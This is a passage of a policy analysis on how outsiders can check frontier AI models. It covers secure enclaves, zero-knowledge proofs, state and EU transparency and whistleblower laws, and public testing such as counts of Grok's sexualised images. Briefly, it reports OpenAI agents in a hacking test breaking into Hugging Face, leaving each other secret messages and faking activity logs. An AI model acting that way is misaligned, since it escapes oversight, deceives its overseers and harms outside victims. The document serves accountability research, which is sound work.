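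*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

In the example, the activations belong to the first overlap and the secret scenarios belong, less directly, to the second. The developer doesn't strictly need to read the scenarios, but it wants to be sure that the group is running the agreed test and not misusing the model, and reading everything is the easiest way to check.

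Evaluators have good reasons to keep their test scenarios from developers. If the scenarios end up in training data, even by accident, the results are no longer reliable. Some tests also contain dangerous or classified material. And a developer that knows exactly what an evaluator measures can raise the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the official emissions test and ran differently during it. Cheating would be easier for an AI developer, which usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

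Developers can promise not to keep logs, but outsiders can't easily check that they keep this promise. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this worry is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, not on the fully secret set.

Secrecy can also limit what testers find. After an early evaluation by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information, and that some duplicated effort may be worth the added independence. How much to keep secret probably depends on the purpose of the test. AISI's months of attack and repair with OpenAI would have been pointless if OpenAI could not see the attacks, but a test of whether a company's claims are true is better kept from the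 company. The academic group could share its 1,000 training scenarios and hide only the other 200.

### Secure enclaves

One solution that Bucknall and colleagues consider is a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets and passes on only what each side needs. Both sides would have to trust it, of course. A secure enclave does the same job with hardware. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that would go roughly like this for the academic group:

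1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. The owner of the machine can't read it.
3. The system takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the fingerprints. This signed report is called an attestation.
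4. The developer and the group each compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to use. If the source code is public, either of them can rebuild the software and should get identical fingerprints.
5. The developer sends in the encrypted checkpoint, and the group sends in its scenarios and its probe.
6. Both approve the code. The enclave runs it, releases the scores to whoever is supposed to get them, and shuts down.

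The approval in the last step is awkward because the code may itself be secret. For example, the code that runs a model reveals the model's architecture. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list can include adding and multiplying numbers, but not any operation that could send data out of the enclave.

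An enclave could also ease a conflict in the new European rules, which allow the Commission to keep its tests secret by having a developer switch off logging. The developer could still record who connected and how much data went out, without seeing the questions. Attestation might also have prevented the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, if the fingerprints had covered the network settings and someone had checked them before the run.

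### What the pilots tested

In the first pilot with two organisations, in 2024, Anthropic and AISI used an enclave to run only five rows of a biology dataset through GPT-2, an old public model that stood in for Anthropic's own (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran three standard benchmarks on a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They used enclaves on ordinary processors, which are far slower than the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models.

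Two pilots in 2026 were more ambitious:

| Pilot | Model | Hardware | Cost of the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and AISI, 2024 | GPT-2 | One type of Nvidia GPU (H100) | 28 minutes in total, of which 71 seconds went on moving data and computing |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Ordinary processors | 2.2 times the price per token of the same processors without an enclave; about 48 times that of a GPU |
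| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights | Eight Nvidia H200 GPUs | About 33% more time when capturing activations |
| Google DeepMind with AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | One Nvidia H100 GPU | Not measured; Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 Nvidia figure of under 5% |

The work by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, is closest to the academic group's plan. Alejandro Tlaie, who also co-wrote the paper on access levels with Charnock, designed a system in which evaluators can capture activations, steer the model and compute some gradients inside an enclave, with controls on what leaves it. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the measurements in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves and has an interest in good results, but they are open about which steps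 take the time.

A GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each new token. To copy out activations, the software has to turn this off and send the instructions one by one. The enclave encrypts this traffic, so more traffic means more delay. In the detailed timings, apparently for another model, a job that normally took 0.45 seconds took 1.57 seconds with activation capture and 2.17 seconds with an enclave as well. Most of the slowdown therefore came from capturing activations, which any evaluator looking inside the model would have to accept. A fivefold slowdown would be unacceptable for a product with millions of users, but it hardly matters for an evaluation of 1,200 scenarios.

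GLM-5.1 is an open model, however, so this pilot had no secret weights to protect. The Google pilot had real secrets on both sides. AVERI, the auditing institute where Miles Brundage works, used prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons and self-harm. Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google could not see the prompts or responses. (OpenMined is the nonprofit that makes the software.)

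This was a real advance on 2024, but Trask and colleagues disclose two gaps. First, Google's model relied on some proprietary code that would have been too hard to replace, so AVERI agreed to the test even though it could not have all of the code inspected. Second, Google's own services signed and checked the attestation, on Google's cloud. An enclave is supposed to remove the need to trust the company that owns the machines, and here that company was also the developer under test. AVERI was still better off than with a promise not to keep logs, because Google could no longer have leaked the prompts through ordinary carelessness and would probably have had to cheat deliberately.

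The Google pilot also tested only what the model wrote, not its activations. Evaluators have used enclaves to capture activations from a very large open model and, separately, to run a secret test on a secret model, but no publicly known project has done both at once.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer run the test itself and prove that it did so correctly, without revealing the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the main steps in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint that ties the developer to those exact weights. The developer then runs the group's scenarios and writes out the whole computation as equations. The group (or a program acting for it) sends random challenges that a developer with a false result would almost certainly fail.

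Most of a model's computation is adding up long lists of products, and a technique called sumcheck makes such sums quick to verify. Each challenge halves the number of terms still in question, so a sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 challenges. At the end, the group knows that the answer came from the committed weights and the stated input. A proof could also cover the probe, since a probe adds only a little arithmetic.

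Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one can be very slow. Xia and colleagues list a system that needs 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights processed 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 1,000 scenarios of that length would take just over nine days on one GPU, and leading models are far larger. Proving times seem to be falling quickly, though. Xia and colleagues also list a company, Attestable, that reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. At that speed, the 1,000 scenarios would take about 11 hours, although Xia and colleagues warn that figures from different systems are not directly comparable. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

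Some faster methods give up part of the secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a protocol that prepares a proof in milliseconds, whereas an earlier system took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. The new protocol relies on weaker assumptions, and each proof reveals a sample of the model's actual activations and weights. A developer would probably accept that disclosure for an occasional check but not for thousands.

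The bigger drawback for the academic group is that the developer has to see the test to run it. Wang (2026) says this in *NanoZK* about a system that hides weights and activations from auditors but not the prompt from the company running the model. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore best suited to published tests, where they can show whether the company ran the test on the model it says it used.

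### Research that nobody can approve in advance

Enclaves and proofs work best when everyone knows beforehand what the computation will be, which is often not the case in research. If the group's probe gave strange scores for scenarios in one language, the group would want to read the answers, look at other layers and try steering the model. Each step would need new code and fresh approval.

In the 2024 pilot, the participants spent nearly all of the 28 minutes agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. Fifty experiments at that pace would take 23 hours of joint meetings. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing. Researchers can save time by practising on mock data, an approach EleutherAI, a research group, describes for an outside evaluation of private training data. The two sides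 could also approve a whole class of experiments at once, such as any probe on any layer, with a daily limit on how much data leaves. That would help a good deal, but someone would still have to anticipate which class of experiments to approve.

Trusted evaluators have an advantage in open-ended scrutiny. METR could not have written a script in advance for its six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, and an enclave can't interview engineers or find an incident report that nobody has mentioned. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Companies have so far turned to people they trust for their most open-ended scrutiny.

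### Flaws in the hardware and software

Enclaves can also fail. WhatsApp uses them to summarise private messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in this system, eight serious enough that attackers could have got around its privacy guarantees (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Researchers have found weaknesses in the chips as well, and large clusters may leak secrets through the timing of messages between GPUs. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers to see whether anyone would use them. Afterwards a reseller dropped three providers, apparently including one that runs only enclaves.

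Enclaves can still be useful, since Trail of Bits found the WhatsApp problems by auditing the system, and the audit led to fixes. But the risk of such flaws affects where an enclave should be. If the developer sends its checkpoint to an outside cloud, one serious flaw could leak the weights permanently. If the enclave is in the developer's own building, the same flaw mainly endangers the group's scenarios, because the developer already has the weights. Most developers would insist on the second arrangement, and it seems the right one, since the group can write new scenarios if the old ones leak.

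Running the same test on enclaves from several chip brands doesn't solve the problem. Schnabl and colleagues point out that readers can then believe the result from whichever kind of enclave they trust most, but a single broken enclave is enough to leak the secrets.

### Where the trust goes

Each method changes what the two sides learn and whom they have to believe:

| Method | What the developer learns | What the group learns | What someone must still take on trust |
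|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The whole test | Activations or scores | That the developer ran the right checkpoint and won't train on the test |
| Developer's premises | Probably the whole test | Nearly anything it looks at | The same, and that visitors will keep secrets |
| Enclave | When the test ran, its approved code and perhaps the scores | Scores and approved outputs | The chip makers, the software, and whoever checks the attestation |
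| Zero-knowledge proof | The whole test | Scores, and proof of where they came from | The mathematics, and that the developer won't train on the test |

For a well-defined test like the group's, technical safeguards largely remove the need for the first and most important kind of trust. The developer doesn't have to trust a few academics to guard its weights, because they never have them. If the test runs in an enclave, the group also depends much less on the developer's promises about logs. Both now rely on chip manufacturers and on the people who review the code. This is an improvement because a manufacturer has many customers and little reason to favour either side, and other reviewers can at least correct a reviewer's mistakes.

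None of these methods shows that the developer submitted the right checkpoint. An attestation or a proof can tie a score to a particular set of weights, but the developer could still submit a tamer version than the one it means to sell. Schnabl and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which the result goes into a public log with the model's fingerprint and users' sessions run in enclaves that check for the same fingerprint. This works only if the developer also serves its customers from enclaves. That has become more plausible, since, according to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference for its users.

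The developer also has to agree to all this. Its engineers must adapt the model's code, supply the checkpoint and approve the experiments, and an enclave gives evaluators no way to compel them. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, but the standards it has in mind are voluntary. The European Commission could go further and order a developer to give access through an enclave or a controlled interface. Evaluators would then no longer need the developer's consent, and the developer would not have to trust them very much.

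## Transparency laws and whistleblower protection as accountability channels

Compelled access and technical safeguards are both ways to give more outsiders access to a model. On the trust-based view, most outsiders don't need it. A few trusted partners can inspect the model under confidentiality agreements. The law can require the company to publish how it manages risk and report serious incidents to the authorities, and it can protect employees who report that the company's statements are false. Journalists, prosecutors and campaigners then have documents and witnesses to work with, so hostile outsiders don't need access to the weights.

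Finance already divides the work this way. A listed American company publishes its accounts, auditors see its books in confidence, and employees can report fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But the comparison only partly supports the argument, because those audits are compulsory and the SEC can demand documents.

California has come closest to an AI version. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that under its law, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the companies' claims. Detailed rules written now might lock in bad policy, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The researchers see the law as a way to avoid both problems, because it starts by producing evidence for later rules.

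### What developers must publish and report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days
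- publish a report with each new model that summarises their risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company
- report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

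A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

Companies may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The public can't get the incident reports or the internal-use summaries through records requests. From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised report on incidents, but the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires that report to omit trade secrets too.

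The duty to provide summaries about internal use is the most novel of these. Companies often use their best models for weeks or months before announcing them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, and they suggest that regular reports may be one of the few ways to catch the risks of internal use early. The default is a summary every three months, but the clause quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule.

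New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, objecting that the original text imposed broad duties without enough detail, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the changes added California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. New York still has a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law.

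Under the European Union's Code of Practice, signatories disclose more information to the regulator than to the public. They give the Commission's AI Office a full safety framework and a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
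|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Framework and a report on each model | Much the same | Summaries, where necessary |
| What only the regulator sees | Internal-use summaries, incident reports | Much the same | Full framework and model reports, incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
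| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of California's duties, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The state's attorney general could seek several such fines at once, but a company would probably worry more about the publicity.

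The federal government has tried to override these laws but has not done so. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed the three-year override proposed in June. A separate bill in July proposed federal audits and transparency reports for leading developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

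### SB 53 in its first year

Fortune (2026) reported that within six weeks the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said the model had reached that level, but OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI denied a breach, saying that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods. No public enforcement action seems to have followed.

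This dispute shows both the value and the weakness of the law. The Midas Project could make its case entirely from published documents, without anyone's permission. But OpenAI had written the rule at issue and could explain what it had meant by it. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason. That may happen often. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute recently found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger points.

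The reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in in July. At a hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Most kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

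Cal OES could perhaps have read that last category more broadly, since OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs in a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But a report to the state would still have been confidential. The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Victims can't be relied on to notice every break-in, and KQED points out that nobody knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

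Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. No one has yet published a measurement of how well companies comply.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that on 21 August OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The legislative session ended ten days later, and there is no public sign that the change passed. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state-recognised system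 of AI auditing. In November, Singer and colleagues still listed incident reporting among the things California needed to strengthen.

The July failure is not a strong reason to give up on disclosure, because a legislature can fix a badly drawn threshold in a sentence or two. But the failure does mean that in its first year the system depended on companies' goodwill more than it should under the division-of-labour argument. OpenAI chose to publish an account of the break-in and to let METR and Redwood Research investigate it.

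### Who may report, what and to whom

Whistleblower laws are meant to bring out information that companies leave out of their disclosures. SB 53's own protections cover a fairly small group, which CalMatters (2025) describes as employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. Contractors, for example, do not qualify.

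SB 53 protects covered employees who disclose information that they have reasonable cause to believe shows a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, and companies may not use contracts or policies to stop them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that officers and directors must receive a quarterly summary of the reports, unless they are among the accused.

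An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way if the employee had not made the report. This helps because employees can usually only guess at their employer's reasons for dismissing them.

Staff outside the small group also have some protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the new rules extend a general California law covering employees in every industry, and help enforce SB 53's transparency duties. The general law protects people who report lawbreaking to the authorities. Since SB 53 makes it illegal to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, an ordinary engineer who reports a misleading safety claim should be protected. This answers much of Winshell's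 criticism, except where a danger breaks no law.

EU law protects more people. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. They can report inside the company or to an authority. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to get the problem fixed. An employer that punishes a whistleblower has to prove that it had other grounds for doing so.

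The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. It is encrypted, accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the source is. Someone at a laboratory in San Francisco could use it, but remedies for retaliation come from the courts of EU member states, which probably could not do much about a dismissal in California.

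The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect workers who report serious dangers from AI, even when no law has been broken, or security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. Workers could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) urged Congress in August to expand the pending proposals. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

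### What happened to people who spoke

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI released former staff from the terms. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

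SB 53 and the EU directive would both restrict such agreements today, at least for reports to the authorities. Dismissal is harder to prevent. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company for retaliation. Kim says that a co-founder dismissed him just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). xAI had not responded publicly when the article appeared. Kim was dismissed in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so his case presumably depends on older Californian law.

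The most recent prominent case directly involves a trusted partnership. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he says OpenAI attributed his dismissal to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni had worked on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable. He was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups, according to Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by people who support AI whistleblowers or have worked at a leading lab.

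OpenAI, by contrast, told ABC News and others that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company who was not entitled to it, and outsiders can't tell who is right. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain what the researchers had shared and to promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

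SB 53 might not protect the three even if their account is entirely accurate. METR and Redwood Research are not authorities, managers or internal investigators, so telling them something is not obviously a protected disclosure. This makes it harder to treat partners and whistleblowers as separate channels, because partners learn much of what they know from staff who are willing to explain things. In their joint letter, the three warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak. If employees think they could lose their jobs for being candid with an evaluator, the partnership gets worse too.

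Another episode from the same summer supports the division of labour. METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Some of the missing history came from inside the company. According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers say that OpenAI left these warnings out of its answer to an earlier letter from Congress.

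So insiders supplied information that the partner had agreed not to look for, and they could do this without showing anyone a model. But the public heard about the warnings only after the break-in. If the two employees had taken their warnings to the attorney general in the spring, they would have needed to show a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, and poor monitoring of an internal test might not have counted as either.

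### How far insiders can replace access

Defenders of the division of labour have a good answer to the security worries about deep access. An AI company's employees already see its internal results, and some can use its unreleased models, so a law that protects them when they report wrongdoing gives no one new access to the weights. Whistleblowers also only need to pass on a document or a description, which is far less dangerous than a model.

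This seems right for weights and unsafeguarded models. It is less clear for trade secrets, since a report may contain some and the agency that receives it could be hacked, as the American bank supervisor was. SB 53 limits that risk by protecting reports to a few recipients, not public disclosures. The remaining risk is small compared with that of giving fifty organisations accounts on an unreleased model.

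The harder question is whether anyone will speak. The arithmetic is the same as for leaks among partners, except that here a larger number is good news. The table gives the chance of at least one report if each employee who knows about a false safety claim decides independently. The rates are only illustrative:

| Chance that each person reports | 5 people know | 50 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 92% |
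| 2.5%, after a frightening dismissal | 12% | 72% |

A secret is quite likely to come out if fifty people know it, but probably not if only five do. A company can therefore make itself much harder to check by telling fewer of its staff. This doesn't require a bad motive, since many companies already restrict sensitive results for good security reasons. Assuming that each person decides independently whether to speak up may also overstate the chance of disclosure, because colleagues watch what happens to each other and may all decide to stay quiet.

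Employees also have weak personal incentives to report. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases. SB 53 provides no award, and even 30% of its maximum fine for a single violation would be $300,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. Protection against dismissal can make speaking out less risky, but it doesn't make up for years of lawsuits or a damaged reputation in a small industry.

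Disclosure and testimony can't reveal results that nobody has obtained. An employee can reveal an experiment that the company ran and hid, but if the company never ran it, the employee can at most reveal that someone suggested it and was turned down.

### An understated test result

In a hypothetical case, a developer promises in its framework to apply extra safeguards to any model that scores 60% or more on a test of practical biology. Before release, the company publishes a score of 41% and says that the model is safely below the threshold. That score comes from the ordinary version, which refuses many of the questions. A helpful-only version with better tools would score 62%.

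Suppose first that the company's staff ran the second test and left it out of the published report. The published framework and report would be useful because they record the 41% and the 60%, which makes the company answerable for the comparison, but they would not include the 62%. The company would not have to file an incident report, since nobody has been hurt. If staff were using the model internally, the company's confidential summary for Cal OES might include the higher score, and an official might then notice that it differs from the published one. LawAI argues that both Cal OES and the attorney general need access to specialists to judge this kind of material. The EU's AI Office would get a more detailed report, but the company would have written that one too.

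The best hope would be an employee on the biology testing team, who does the kind of work SB 53 covers, has seen both scores, and could tell the attorney general where to find the records. An employee on another team would probably have seen only the published score. The company could still argue that 41% was an honest figure for the product it sells and that it published the number in good faith, but the attorney general could test that defence against the internal results.

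Now suppose that nobody ran the second test:

| Channel | The company has the 62% score and hides it | The company never ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework and report | Show the claim, but not the higher score | Show the claim, and perhaps that a test is missing |
| Internal-use summary | Might include the score | Can't include it |
| Incident report | None due | None due |
| Whistleblower | Could reveal the score | Could reveal that managers refused to run the test |
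| Someone with a helpful-only version | Could obtain the score again | Could obtain it for the first time |

In the second case the company may not have broken any law, unless its framework had promised the stronger test. Ordinary users could repeat the test on the version they can buy, but the model would refuse many of their questions as well. Someone outside the company would need a version without safeguards to get the real figure. That could be a trusted partner, or the European Commission using its Article 92 powers. A partner's contract would determine whether the public ever saw the result.

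## What outsiders can find with public access alone

In the hypothetical biology case, ordinary users could do little, because the model they can buy would refuse many of the questions. But many harms show up in the product itself, where anyone with an account can look for them. If public testing finds most of what matters, developers can reserve deep access for trusted partners without losing much accountability. Otherwise, the public depends on what those partners are allowed to publish.

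### Testing the product people use

A public tester signs no contract, so no company lawyer has to approve the findings. Anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test. Public testing also doesn't increase the risk of a leak, because testers get only what the company already sells.

Public testers even have one advantage over partners, which is that they examine the finished product. METR never had the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in 2023, and in 2026 the UK institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. Someone who opens an account gets the model with its filters, hidden instructions and tools, in the combination that customers use. (The company can change that combination the next day without telling anyone, so replication is less tidy in practice than it sounds.)

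### Counting Grok's images

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also works inside the social network X. Around the end of 2025, X users began asking it to turn photos of real people, some of them children, into sexualised pictures, which then appeared publicly on X.

Three outside groups measured the scale of this. AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* first, on 5 January 2026. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* describes the newspaper's analysis and another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's detailed figures.

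| Group | What it examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests | 53% of images showed people in minimal attire, 81% of them women |
| The New York Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | At least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 of about 4.6 million images, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children; 101 images appeared to sexualise children |

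These results are more consistent than they appear. Multiplying AI Forensics' two percentages gives roughly 43% of images showing women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%, although the samples and definitions differed. CCDH's share is higher at least partly because it also counted men and children.

CCDH extrapolated from its 101 images to an estimate of more than 23,000. Even if it classified every image correctly, sampling error means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives the figure as "at least" 23,000, a stronger claim than the sample can support. But the range is narrow enough to show that this was not an isolated glitch.

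The first reactions were quick. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. X restricted the feature two days later, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, though the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photos. On 26 January, the European Commission announced its own investigation in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service.

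It is hard to say how much of this the studies caused. The two largest estimates came out on 22 January, after X had restricted the feature and Ofcom had opened its case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) attributes the investigation to "widespread reports", which presumably came from users and journalists as well as researchers.

Enforcement has been much slower. By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to illegal content but had not yet made a finding. It can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the EU case as undecided.

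Outsiders can also check whether a promised fix has worked without access to a model's weights. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June on an investigation that found these deepfakes still on the platform. A day after an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect on 2 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU.

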